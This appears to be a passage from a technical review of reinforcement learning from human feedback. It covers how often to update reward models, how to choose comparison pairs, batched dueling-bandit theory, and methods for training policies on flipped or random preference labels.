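$$\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\left[\nabla \ln \pi(Y) - \nabla \ln \pi(Y')\right] + \epsilon\left[\nabla \ln \pi(Y) + \nabla \ln \pi(Y')\right]$$

The first term makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. Both can still become less likely, and the lost probability then goes to other text that the reward model has not scored. The second term makes both answers more likely, regardless of which is better.

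Asghari and colleagues show that the constant works, but not why. If the answers were ordinary samples from the policy, the constant should have no effect on average, because raising every sampled answer equally cancels out. But their policies draw each token of a candidate answer from only the five most likely, so the constant steadily moves probability towards those five tokens and away from the thousands of others. This may stop the policy from drifting into text that it rarely samples and so cannot correct. If so, a system that samples differently might need a different remedy.

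### Choosing pairs that are worth a label

The fourth method keeps the 64-label interval but no longer picks pairs at random. Sixteen answers make 120 possible pairs, and the method selects for labeling the pair about which the reward model is most uncertain.

To estimate this uncertainty, the researchers attached 100 small networks to the reward model. Each starts with different random weights and includes a random component that never changes, so their predictions differ at first. As the networks train on the same labels, their predictions converge for the kinds of answer that the labels cover. For every pair of answers, the program calculates 100 probabilities that one answer beats the other, then picks the pair whose probabilities have the highest variance. The extra networks increase the number of parameters by well under 5%.

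When labels are noisy, the variance of the networks' predictions is a good guide to which pairs to label. If all 100 networks predict 0.5 for a pair, the two answers are probably equally good, and a label would be random. If half the networks predict 0.1 for another pair and the other half predict 0.9, the average is also 0.5, but the variance is 0.16 instead of zero, and a label would help to show which half is right. A program that selected pairs only because their average was near 0.5 would treat these two pairs alike and use many of its labels on ties.

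Asghari and colleagues give an example in which a user asks whether a comment on drinking water is positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral." Random selection uses some of its labels on pairs like the first.

Choosing which pairs of answers to compare can help even when the policy never changes. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, reported in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), updated only the reward model. Using uncertainty to choose the pairs still led to high performance with far fewer labels. The best method randomly drew two reward models from the range consistent with the labels and compared the answer each scored highest.

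Frequent updates can also fail when the pairs are badly chosen. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proves this for a method that updates after every comparison. Its example has three answers, one good and two equally bad. The method favours answers that might be much better than a reference answer, which in the simplest case is the good one. If the first comparison is between the two bad answers, neither has been tested against the reference, so both still look promising. The method then draws both answers for its next comparison from a policy that favours these two, and compares them with each other again.

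With a probability of at least 16%, this method stays far from the best policy for a number of updates that grows exponentially with $r_{\max}/\beta$, the range of possible rewards divided by the strength of the KL penalty. If that ratio is 10, this result covers about 11,000 updates. Li and Yan instead compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy. Updates are just as frequent, but the comparisons reduce the uncertainty that matters for improving the policy. Their proofs assume that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and their guarantee for the new method covers a small fixed set of answers with no prompts.

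### How much of the gain comes from frequency

Asghari and colleagues report that the periodic method and both online methods did much better than offline training, and that the method with chosen pairs did best. The tenfold saving in labels is for that method. They plot the other methods' win rates but do not state how many labels each would have saved.

The two online methods give the cleanest comparison because they update at the same interval. The difference between them comes mainly from choosing pairs. The version that chooses pairs also used a slightly larger network to produce its scores, but this is unlikely to explain the difference, because the researchers found that the larger network did not help the other methods.

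The difference between the online and periodic methods is harder to interpret, because they differed in more than the update interval. The online policy continued from its previous weights, and its signals included the constant that prevents collapse. It learned from the best and worst of 16 answers, whereas the periodic policy learned from random pairs. It also took an additional step on unlabelled prompts after each batch. Any of these differences could have raised its win rate at the same number of labels. More total training does not explain the headline result, however, because the online policy had taken about 625 steps by 20,000 labels, compared with up to 3,125 for the offline policy trained on 200,000.

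The comparison at 20,000 labels also does not test periodic updating, because the periodic method made its first update after 25,600 labels and was identical to offline training until then. The headline figure therefore compares a method that updated its reward model more than 300 times during labelling with one that introduced no new policy in that time.

Asghari and colleagues mention that earlier studies of methods for choosing informative comparisons reported savings of two to five times. If those figures applied here and the effects multiplied, the rest of the online method would also account for a factor of two to five. This estimate is very rough because the earlier studies used a narrower range of prompts and different baselines.

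The researchers also say that periodic training works better with shorter intervals. This is plausible, but they tested only one periodic interval, and the Anthropic study they cite for the benefits of periodic updates did not vary its interval either. Ackermann and colleagues found that shorter intervals made training worse when they retrained on old labels, probably because PPO's value function needed time to recover after each reset. The Google DeepMind method has no value function, so it avoids this problem.

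### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also expect their method to match, with a million labels, what offline training would achieve with a billion. This is an extrapolation from the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where $w$ is the win rate after $n$ labels. The constant $a$ is the number of labels at which the policy draws level with the starting model, and $b$ determines how quickly it improves after that. The researchers fitted separate values of $a$ and $b$ to the best online method and to offline training. If one method has a larger $b$, its advantage keeps growing. To get from a tenfold saving at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold saving at a million, $b$ would have to be about 2.2 times as large for the online method.

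The million-label figure extrapolates to five times the 200,000 training prompts, and the billion-label figure to 5,000 times, so small errors in the fit have large effects. If the offline curve is right at 200,000 labels but its $b$ is 10% higher than the fitted value, the projected saving falls from 1,000 to about 460. If $b$ is 10% lower, the saving rises to about 2,600.

The formula also assumes that both methods' win rates keep rising towards 100%. Overoptimisation could make the offline policy level off well below that, and then no number of labels would let it catch up and the saving would have no meaningful value. The online policy might level off too. Unlike the tenfold saving, which is an experimental result, the thousandfold saving is a guess about how the two curves continue.

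### Noise without systematic error

The labels in this experiment were noisy. When the gold model scores one answer 0.4 higher than another, the program draws the label at random, with a 0.6 probability of favoring the higher-scoring answer. About four in ten labels on such pairs therefore favor the lower-scoring answer. The online method learned well from batches of 64 of these noisy labels, which is evidence that frequent updates can work despite random noise. Asghari and colleagues do not report what share of all labels favored the lower-scoring answer, so the experiment's flip rate can't be compared with those of human annotators.

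This is also the easiest kind of noise to learn from. Errors become rare as the difference between the answers grows, exactly as the reward model's formula assumes. Christiano and colleagues allowed for people who answer carelessly even on easy pairs. Each error is also independent of the others. In a real project, one tired annotator could label most of a batch of 64, and the errors in that batch would share a cause. The gold model stays fixed during a run and labels answers immediately, so the policy does not change between generating answers and receiving their labels.

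The gold model both labels the comparisons and scores the results, as in Wolf and colleagues' simulation, so by this standard its labels contain no systematic error. Part of the tenfold saving could come from learning the gold model's mistakes more efficiently, and only human judges could measure how much.

Researchers outside Google would find the results hard to check, because the prompts come from an internal Google collection and Asghari and colleagues say they did not aim to give enough detail for others to reproduce their work.

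### Theory in which a few updates are enough

Research on dueling bandits, a branch of statistics, suggests that such frequent updates may be unnecessary. A learner has $K$ options, such as rival ranking formulas for a search engine, and finds the best by comparing two at a time. Option $i$ beats option $j$ with a fixed probability, independently of other comparisons. Regret measures how far the compared options fall short of the best one, summed over all comparisons. If the best option would beat the two being compared 60% and 70% of the time, it exceeds an even chance by 0.1 and 0.2, so the comparison adds the average, 0.15, to the regret.

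Most earlier work let the learner change its plan after every comparison. Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan (2022), in *Batched Dueling Bandits*, asked what happens if it can do so only $B$ times in $T$ comparisons. In their simplest method, the learner compares every remaining pair $c$ times and then drops any option that loses to another by more than

$$\gamma = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2c}}$$

where $\delta$ is a small permitted chance of error. A fourfold increase in $c$ halves this margin. Each batch is larger than the last by a factor of $T^{1/B}$, so small early batches remove the clearly bad options and large later ones separate the close contenders. The same factor appears in the upper limit on expected regret:

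$$\mathbb{E}[R(T)] \le 3K\,T^{1/B} \ln(6TK^2B) \sum_{j} \frac{1}{\epsilon_j}$$

Here $\epsilon_j$ is how far option $j$ falls short of the best one, and the sum leaves out options with $\epsilon_j = 0$. For a million comparisons, the factor $T^{1/B}$ takes these values:

| Number of updates, $B$ | $T^{1/B}$ |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 100 |
| 6 | 10 |
| 12 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 (after every comparison) | 1.0 |

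Going from two updates to 20 reduces the factor by 99.8%, and the remaining 999,980 updates can only halve it, because a bad option remains at most until the end of the current batch. If batches double in size, an option that a continually updated learner would drop after 1,000 comparisons might last for about 2,000. The required number of updates grows with the logarithm of $T$, so a thousand times more data requires only about ten more updates.

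However, updating only a very few times is not enough. Agarwal and colleagues prove that any method with $B$ batches has regret at least proportional to $T^{1/B}/B^2$ on some problem.

Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan (2022), in *An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit Problem*, then improved the method so that its regret nearly matches the best earlier limits for continual updating when $T$ is large. They tested it on sushi preferences, Irish election ballots and search rankings, using between 100,000 and a million comparisons. With fewer than 30 updates, it had lower regret on all six datasets than one well-known method that updates after every comparison, and it performed about as well as the strongest such method on five of them.

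Random label noise makes each of these batches longer but adds few batches. If 60% of labels are random, a true advantage of 0.1 shrinks to 0.04 in the labels, and the learner needs about six times as many comparisons to detect it. The factor $T^{1/B}$ does not depend on the size of the advantage.

### Why both findings can be true

The theory assumes a fixed list of options with fixed probabilities, and one option, the Condorcet winner, that beats each of the others more often than not. Under these assumptions, a comparison from the first batch remains equally useful throughout, and the learner can try any option at any time. A language model, however, can only give annotators answers that it currently writes. An excellent answer that the starting policy would write once in a million attempts will almost certainly not appear among its first 25,600 pairs. A few updates may make that answer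 common enough to receive labels. Updating a language model therefore makes new options available to compare, as well as making better use of the old ones.

The statistics of such a system are much less well understood. Chen, Chi and colleagues write in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that sharp results on how much data a learner needs exist only for relatively basic settings. Their book deals mostly with problems whose situations and actions fit in a finite table, and no such table could hold every answer a language model might write.

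The Google DeepMind results also contradict the theory less directly than they appear to from the number of updates alone. Offline training never revises its choice of comparisons, and such a method has the worst guarantee under the theory. The periodic method revises its choice about seven times in 200,000 labels, but at equal intervals, so it doesn't use any of the first 25,600 labels until it has all of them. Under the theory, batches should be small at first and large later.

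Batches that started at 64 labels and doubled each time would produce eight updates within the first 20,000 labels and about 12 within 200,000. Retraining from scratch 12 times would be feasible and would avoid the risks of continuing from old weights. Asghari and colleagues did not test such a schedule, or any interval between 64 and 25,600 labels. If it performed nearly as well as their online method, most of the benefit of frequent updates would come from making the first few early.

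## Experiments that flip preference labels on purpose

Asghari and colleagues did not report the flip rate of their simulated labels, but other researchers set the flip rate themselves. They swap the winner and the loser in a randomly chosen share ε of the preference pairs, train on the result and test the model on unflipped labels. Flipping 40% of the labels is equivalent to assigning 80% of them at random, because about half of the random labels will be correct by chance.

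Two papers from 2024 flipped preference labels on purpose and reached conclusions that seem to conflict, mostly because they measured different things at different flip rates. One concluded that reward models tolerate flip rates of 30% to 40%, and the other that a small rise in the flip rate can badly damage a policy.

### A tolerant reward model and a sensitive policy

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models on four public datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, SafeRLHF and a set of votes from the LMSYS chatbot arena. They started from OPT (350 million parameters), TinyLlama (1 billion), and the base and chat versions of Llama 2 (7 billion). They measured accuracy as the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred answer higher. They describe accuracy as unaffected until 30% to 40% of the labels are wrong. With 30% of labels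 flipped, the reward models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy, and 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept at least 90%.

These percentages understate the loss, because a reward model that guesses at random is right half the time. A model that falls from 70% to 63% keeps 90% of its accuracy but loses about a third of its lead over guessing. The worst result, for the base version of Llama 2 on HH-RLHF, would correspond to a fall from 70% to 55%, a loss of three-quarters of that lead. In most of the results, the reward models can reasonably be called "fairly robust" to flipped labels, but not unaffected by them.

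Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the quality of the trained policy instead. Their policy, T5-Large (770 million parameters), summarized Reddit posts and wrote replies in Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. For each prompt, it generated eight answers, and the researchers grouped them into four pairs. A gold reward model with 11 billion parameters picked the winner of each pair, and the researchers corrupted its choices before training the policy with DPO. They then used the gold model to calculate the trained policy's win rate against the starting policy.

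Below a flip rate of 30%, each additional 10 points of flips lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Later papers tend to quote the 30-point drop without mentioning that it applies to flip rates above 40%. Both experiments found moderate losses over the range where they overlap.

A steeper fall at high flip rates is expected. Flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies the better answer's lead in them by 1 − 2ε, so each additional 10 percentage points of flips lowers this factor by 0.2. The first 10 points remove a fifth of the signal, but going from 30% to 40% removes half of what is left, and going from 40% to 50% removes the rest.

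The flip rates in the two experiments are also not quite comparable, because Gao and colleagues started from labels that were correct by the gold model's standard, while Shen and colleagues flipped human and machine-made labels that already contained errors. If 20% of a dataset's labels are wrong and a researcher flips 30% at random, some flips correct existing mistakes, and 38% of the labels end up wrong (0.2 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.2 × 0.3). Shen and colleagues suspect that HH-RLHF started with more noise than the other datasets, because the predictions of reward models trained on it became uncertain at lower flip rates.

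### How flips shrink margins

Random flips pull the probability P that labels favour the better answer towards one half. The earlier formula for this can also take the form

$$P' = P + \varepsilon(1-2P)$$

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *ROPO* that the preference a DPO policy learns shifts in the same way if training reaches its optimum. With P = 0.9 and ε = 0.3, the learned preference is 0.9 − 0.24 = 0.66. The better answer still scores higher, but the margin, the score difference that best fits the labels, is much smaller. The table gives the margins for ε = 0.3.

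| True probability P | Margin without flips | Probability after flips | Margin after flips | Share of margin left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 40% |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 37% |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 30% |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 18% |

Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so a reward model that fitted these shrunken margins perfectly would lose no accuracy. Consistent with this, Shen and colleagues found that as they flipped more labels, their reward models' predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 but in most cases did not cross it. On UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels lowered the average gap between the reward model's confidence and its accuracy from 0.183 to 0.086, probably because the original reward model was overconfident.

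Policy optimisation also uses the size of the margin. The policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the reference policy writes two answers equally often and β is 0.5, the value in Gao and colleagues' main experiment, a margin of 2.20 makes the better answer 81 times as likely as the other. The optimised policy then writes the better answer in 99% of the cases where it writes one of the two. A margin of 0.66 makes the better answer 3.8 times as likely, which lowers the share to 79%.

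Flips shrink large margins most, as the table shows, so the policy loses much of the distinction between a clearly better answer and an overwhelmingly better one. A lower β would not fully restore that distinction, because it scales all margins by the same proportion, and it would also magnify random errors in the scores. Gao and colleagues tried raising β, hoping that a policy closer to the reference would learn fewer mistakes. This generally did not help and sometimes lowered the win rate, which makes sense if the margins were already too small.

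In a more recent experiment, flipping labels reduced win rate much more than accuracy on one dataset and did the reverse on another. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, trained the one-billion-parameter model Pythia-1B on HH Golden, a dataset in which the preferred answers are much better than the rejected ones. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered DPO's accuracy from 98.9% to 93.5%, but its win rate against the starting model fell from 87% to 34%. On UltraFeedback, flipping 40% lowered accuracy from 68.2% to 51.9%, barely better than guessing, but the win rate fell only from 67.0% to 64.4%. Margin shrinkage therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The two measures can diverge because accuracy is based on how a policy ranks answers from the dataset, while win rate is based on the answers it writes itself.

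Flipped labels do more harm when a model trains on them repeatedly. Liang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B to summarise Reddit posts with 20% of the labels flipped. DPO's win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries was 56.8% after one pass through the data and 48.6% after three. A policy trained on a wrong label several times can memorise it instead of averaging it with the others. Larger models may do this more easily. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, the base Llama 2 model kept a smaller share of its accuracy than either of the smaller models on all four datasets.

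### When the order survives

Im and Li prove a result about order alone. They count a pair as an error if the policy ranks its answers wrongly, whatever the margin, and they study a policy early in training, before it has fitted the labels closely. In their setting, the prompts form two clusters in the model's internal representation, and the right answer for one cluster is the wrong answer for the other. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the error rate stays close to zero as long as

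$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1}{2} - C\,\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}$$

where N is the number of labels, γ measures how tight the clusters are and C is a constant. Going from 1,000 labels to 100,000 brings the tolerable flip rate about eight times closer to one half. Loose clusters have the opposite effect, since the factor (2 + γ)/γ is 2 when γ is 2 but 17 when γ is 1/8.

They tested the prediction by training Llama-3.1-8B to judge short statements about a model's attitudes. For statements about willingness to make "acausal trades", the average representations of the two kinds of statement were 18.3 apart, and accuracy fell only at high flip rates. For statements about a desire to remove safety precautions, the distance was 5.1, and accuracy fell at lower flip rates. A smaller Llama model separated the two kinds of statement less well on both topics and was less robust to flipped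 labels. The amount of label noise that training can tolerate therefore depends partly on the model, and a developer can check this before training by measuring these distances.

The statements are much simpler than the pairs of long answers that annotators usually compare. Because the theorem covers only order, it is compatible with Gao and colleagues' results, in which the policy became worse while a clear majority of the labels were still correct.

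### A loss that cancels the flips on average

If developers know ε, they can correct the training loss. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive a loss whose average over random flips equals the loss on clean labels. Let $L_{\text{rec}}$ be the ordinary loss for a label as recorded, and $L_{\text{rev}}$ the loss if the same label were reversed. Suppose the new loss is $A L_{\text{rec}} + B L_{\text{rev}}$, with two weights still to find. If $L_{\text{true}}$ is the loss for the true label and $L_{\text{false}}$ the loss for its reverse, the average over flips is

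$$\left[(1-\varepsilon)A + \varepsilon B\right] L_{\text{true}} + \left[\varepsilon A + (1-\varepsilon) B\right] L_{\text{false}}$$

This equals the clean loss if the first bracket is 1 and the second is 0. Solving the two equations gives $A = (1-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$ and $B = -\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so the corrected loss is

$$\hat{L} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{rec}} - \varepsilon\, L_{\text{rev}}}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

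With ε = 0.3, the weights are 1.75 and −0.75. In the earlier example, where the model scored the better answer 1 point higher, the ordinary loss was 0.31 for a correct label and 1.31 for a wrong one. The corrected loss is −0.44 for a correct label and 2.06 for a wrong one. Averaged over correct and flipped labels, it is 0.7 × (−0.44) + 0.3 × 2.06 = 0.31, the same as the clean loss. The same correction works for a reward model, because its loss has the same form.

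The price is variance. The corrected loss takes one of two values, and the distance between them is the score difference $u$ divided by 1 − 2ε. Its variance over random flips is therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{L}) = \frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,u^2}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

| Flip rate ε | Weight on recorded label | Weight on reversed label | Variance when u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.13 | −0.13 | 0.14 |
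| 0.20 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.44 |
| 0.30 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1.3 |
| 0.40 | 3.0 | −2.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.45 | 5.5 | −4.5 | 25 |
| 0.49 | 25.5 | −24.5 | 625 |

Chowdhury and colleagues point out that multiplying the loss by 1 − 2ε keeps its variance bounded and leaves the best policy unchanged. But it also shrinks the useful differences in the loss by the same factor. The signal is therefore no easier to find, and the number of labels needed still rises steeply as ε approaches one half. A team that updates after every few dozen labels would need small steps so that later batches could average out these large swings.

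The correction also adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the weight that DPO gives each label's gradient. When ε is 0.4, this adds 2 to a weight that otherwise never exceeds 1. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones, so the average update is in the right direction. But the added weight doesn't shrink as the policy fits a label better, so a large model that can fit each label separately could keep increasing its margins without limit, including those on wrong labels.

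Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, with GPT-2 Large as the policy and a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in reward and flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, DPO's mean reward was 0.88, compared with 0.99 for robust DPO. DPO on clean labels also reached 0.99. With a separate reward model and PPO, the correction raised the mean reward from 0.78 to 0.94. The conditions were favourable because every pair had the same flip rate.

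Liang and colleagues found much smaller benefits on other tasks. With 40% of the labels flipped on Reddit summaries, Mistral-7B's win rate was 52.6% with robust DPO and 49.6% with DPO. With 20% flipped, robust DPO was slightly worse than DPO, at 54.4% compared with 56.8%. Liang and colleagues suggest that the correction works only if ε matches the actual flip rate, which nobody knows for real labels. Chowdhury and colleagues recommend trying several values of ε and keeping the one that works best on held-out data, but ordinary held-out labels contain errors too.

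### Smoothing, filtering and reweighting

Label smoothing is an older remedy, which Mitchell adapted to DPO in 2023. It adds the two losses instead of subtracting one from the other:

$$\bar{L} = (1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{rec}} + \varepsilon\, L_{\text{rev}}$$

Label smoothing trains the policy to give each label a probability of 1 − ε instead of 1, so training stops increasing the margin once the policy reaches that probability. This limits how closely the policy can fit a wrong label, but it also shrinks margins that the flips have already shrunk. In the example with P = 0.9 and ε = 0.3, flips lower the probability to 0.66 and smoothing lowers it further, to 0.56. On the film reviews, smoothing gave DPO a mean reward of 0.83, below ordinary DPO, but it improved PPO from 0.78 to 0.87. Choosing a poor smoothing rate is less risky than choosing a poor rate in robust DPO, because the weights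 stay small.

Gao and colleagues tested filtering, which removes doubtful pairs before training, by dropping pairs whose answers had similar gold rewards. This did not help when they had flipped labels uniformly, because flips were just as common among the pairs they kept. But when they had simulated annotators who make more mistakes on these close pairs, dropping over half of the data improved the policy at every flip rate. However, they used the gold model itself to decide which pairs were close, and a developer who had such a model could use it to get the right labels.

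*ROPO* uses the policy's own disagreement with a label, rather than an outside model, as a sign that the label may be wrong. In ordinary DPO, a label has the most influence on training when the policy strongly disagrees with it. With the setting Liang and colleagues use, a label's influence is greatest when the policy is close to undecided and falls to a quarter of that level when the policy strongly disagrees. After each round of training, they remove the 20% of pairs with the highest losses. They then generate new answers for the affected prompts and add some of them to the data as losing answers.

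| Flipped labels | DPO | ROPO's loss only | With filtering | With filtering and new answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.6% | 89.2% | 89.4% | 91.1% |
| 20% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.2% | 88.6% |
| 40% | 82.7% | 86.3% | 88.1% | 87.7% |

These are win rates for Mistral-7B after training on UltraFeedback, with GPT-4 as the judge. Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part of the method, but changing the loss accounts for more of the improvement in these results when labels are flipped. The method does not need ε, but it does require choosing in advance what share of the pairs to remove. If that share is too high, filtering is likely to remove correct labels on unusual or difficult prompts first, because a policy's predictions also conflict with correct labels it has not yet learned to match.

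Reweighting keeps all the pairs but changes their influence. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, show that the right weights could cancel the effect of flips completely. In the running example, giving labels that favour the better answer 4.6 times the weight of those that favour the worse one would restore a probability of 0.66 to 0.9. Choosing these weights requires knowing which answer is better. Earlier reweighting methods learned the weights from a small set of trusted labels.

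Qu and colleagues replace the trusted labels with a consistency test. They translate each prompt into Chinese and back into English, and train a small network to choose weights that make the policy's preference the same for both versions. They report that the benefits are clearer at medium and high flip rates. But a policy can be consistent and still wrong, since one that has learned to favour long answers will probably favour them whatever the wording of the prompt.

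Other methods choose which labels to use during training. Huang, Ban and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization*, found that flipping 20% of the HH-RLHF labels clearly reduced DPO's performance on a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Their scheduler selects part of each batch based on the policy's current state, favouring pairs that have a large margin and a preferred answer the policy is unlikely to write. On AlpacaEval 2, a general test of chat models, it raised win rates by 3.0% to 12.4% over the methods they compared it with. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, instead add a setting that controls how much training relies on each pair. Developers don't need to know the flip rate to use either method, but they do have to tune both.

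### When errors depend on the pair

Uniform flips are convenient for research because a single flip rate describes them, but real mistakes are more common on near-ties. *RE-PO* also mentions inconsistent instructions, differences in expertise and careless or hostile annotators, which could affect some kinds of pairs more than others.

A correction based on the average flip rate then corrects hard pairs too little and easy pairs too much. Suppose half the pairs are easy, with P = 0.9 and a flip rate of 5%, and half are hard, with P = 0.6 and a flip rate of 35%. The average flip rate is 20%. On the hard pairs, 53% of labels favour the better answer, and robust DPO with ε = 0.2 raises this to 55%, short of the true 60%. On the easy pairs, 86% of labels favour the better answer, and the correction raises this to 110%. No finite margin fits a probability above 1, so training would keep widening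 the margin between the two answers.

Xu and colleagues tested several methods on preference labels whose flips depended on the pair. A program scored each pair on features such as answer length and reversed the label if the score exceeded a threshold. The table gives Pythia-1B's accuracy on clean UltraFeedback test pairs.

| Method | No added flips | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 55.4% | 51.9% |
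| Label smoothing | 67.2% | 59.0% | 56.7% | 53.9% |
| Robust DPO | 70.1% | 61.7% | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| ROPO | 70.8% | 58.9% | 55.2% | 54.1% |
| Xu and colleagues' method | 73.1% | 69.8% | 71.0% | 70.8% |

Robust DPO did better than ordinary DPO with up to 30% of labels flipped but worse at 40%, where its large weights probably amplified the errors. Larger models did not solve the problem. With Llama-3.1-8B and 40% of labels flipped, the first four methods in the table scored between 64.0% and 66.6%, while Xu and colleagues' own method scored 78.9%.

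Their method resembles the allowance that Christiano and colleagues made for careless answers in 2017, except that it estimates a separate flip rate for each pair. The loss is

$$-\log\left[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x (1-p)\right]$$

where $p$ is the policy's predicted probability for the recorded winner and $\varepsilon_x$ is the estimated flip rate for that pair. A small model predicts $\varepsilon_x$ from features of the pair, and training alternates between this model and the policy. If $\varepsilon_x$ is above one half, the label counts as evidence for the other answer. The method must therefore have features that predict where mistakes occur. In this experiment it did, because the program that created the flips and the model that detected them used the same kind of formula and overlapping features. Real annotators' mistakes may be much harder to predict.

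Errors that cluster on hard pairs are not always more harmful than uniform flips. Gao and colleagues compared uniform flips with two kinds of noise that mostly affect close pairs, and found similar losses at equal flip rates. In their simulations, however, every pair was more likely to get a correct label than a wrong one. Xu and colleagues' program reversed every label above its threshold, so some recognisable kinds of pair had mostly wrong labels. With P = 0.9 and a flip rate of 80% in one group of pairs, the group's labels favour the better answer only 26% of the time, and a model that fits them learns the wrong order. Uniform flips cannot cause this reversal at rates below 50%, but clustered flips can at an average rate of only 20%, if the group makes up a quarter of the data and all other labels are correct.

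Labels alone are not enough to identify such a group. Annotators who prefer an answer 90% of the time but have 80% of their choices reversed produce the same record as annotators who prefer it 26% of the time. Xu and colleagues prove that their estimate of the flip rates converges if the policy already predicts the true preferences. They therefore train the flip-rate model first, using what the policy learns at the start of training. On HH Golden with 20% flips, accuracy was 97% to 99% with this step and 77% to 85% without it. The method relies on the policy learning the general pattern before the exceptions, and then treats the exceptions as mistakes. If people really do judge long answers by a different standard, the method could remove that true preference too.

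## When most preference labels are random

A model can learn from a dataset that is mostly noise if the labels still favour the better answers overall, as they did in the flipping experiments at flip rates of up to 40%. Other datasets that are mostly noise either give the model nothing to learn from or lead it to learn the opposite of what people want.

### Coin flips and reversed labels

If one answer in each pair is clearly better and 80% of 1,000 labels are coin flips, annotators chose the better answer 200 times on purpose and about 400 times by luck. About 600 labels are then correct, and the flip rate ε is 0.4. If all the labels are coin flips, about 500 are correct and ε is 0.5. If 70% of the labels are reversed, only 300 are correct.

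As in the flipping experiments, errors multiply the better answer's lead in the labels by 1 − 2ε. This factor is 0.2 in the first dataset, so the better answer keeps a fifth of its lead. It is zero in the second, which eliminates the lead, and −0.4 in the third, so the worse answer leads.

When every label is a coin flip, collecting more labels doesn't help, and training on them can do harm. In a thousand coin flips, the number of heads is typically about 16 away from 500. If slightly more of the labels happen to favour answers with bullet points, the reward model will score bullet points higher, and the policy will write more of them.

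Labels that are 70% reversed contain as much information as labels that are 30% reversed, because a developer who knew about the reversal could swap every winner and loser. If the developer doesn't know, better training makes the policy worse, as it did when OpenAI's code reversed the sign of the reward. Even if every annotator carelessly guesses, ε only reaches 0.5, so a higher rate needs a shared cause, such as instructions that most annotators misread. A trusted person can detect 70% reversal by checking 100 labels, since about 30 would be correct instead of 50 or more.

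### The cost in extra labels

Suppose honest annotators would choose the better of two similar answers with probability 1/2 + δ. Random labels shrink this lead to (1 − q)δ, because 1 − 2ε equals 1 − q. In a sample of $n$ labels, the share that favours the better answer varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. For the lead to be $z$ standard deviations above zero, the number of labels has to be

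$$n = \frac{z^2}{4\,\delta^2\,(1-q)^2}$$

The dataset therefore needs 1/(1 − q)² times as many labels as one with no random labels. The table uses a true preference of 60% (δ = 0.1) and a lead of two standard deviations.

| Random share q | Flip rate ε | Recorded share for the better answer | Labels needed | Multiple of the clean cost | Honest labels among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60% | 100 | 1 | 100 |
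| 0.5 | 0.25 | 55% | 400 | 4 | 200 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 52% | 2,500 | 25 | 500 |
| 0.99 | 0.495 | 50.1% | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The last column shows why filtering is attractive. At q = 0.8, the 2,500 labels include 500 honest ones, five times as many as the developer would need if it could remove the random ones. The developer needs the extra honest labels to offset the variation that the random ones add.

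These figures assume that the random labels are independent and equally common on every pair, that the other labels are honest, and that the learner weights all labels equally. They also assume a near-tie. On a pair where honest annotators would agree 99% of the time, one honest label is nearly always enough, while a dataset with q = 0.8 needs about 100 labels for the same lead of two standard deviations. That is more than 25 times as many, but the total is still small.

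With a short update interval, each batch contains very little information. At q = 0.8, a batch of 64 labels on near-ties provides about as much information as 2.6 clean labels, and a weekly round of 4,400 provides as much as 176. If the learner keeps what it learned from earlier batches, the update interval doesn't change the total number of labels it needs.

### Image classifiers with 100 random labels for each clean one

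*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) reports tests with much larger shares of random labels than the preference experiments used. The researchers kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added images with random labels. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they added up to 100 random labels for each clean one. At that maximum, about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10.1 if all had been random. A small convolutional network, a standard design for images, still recognised 91% of the test digits.

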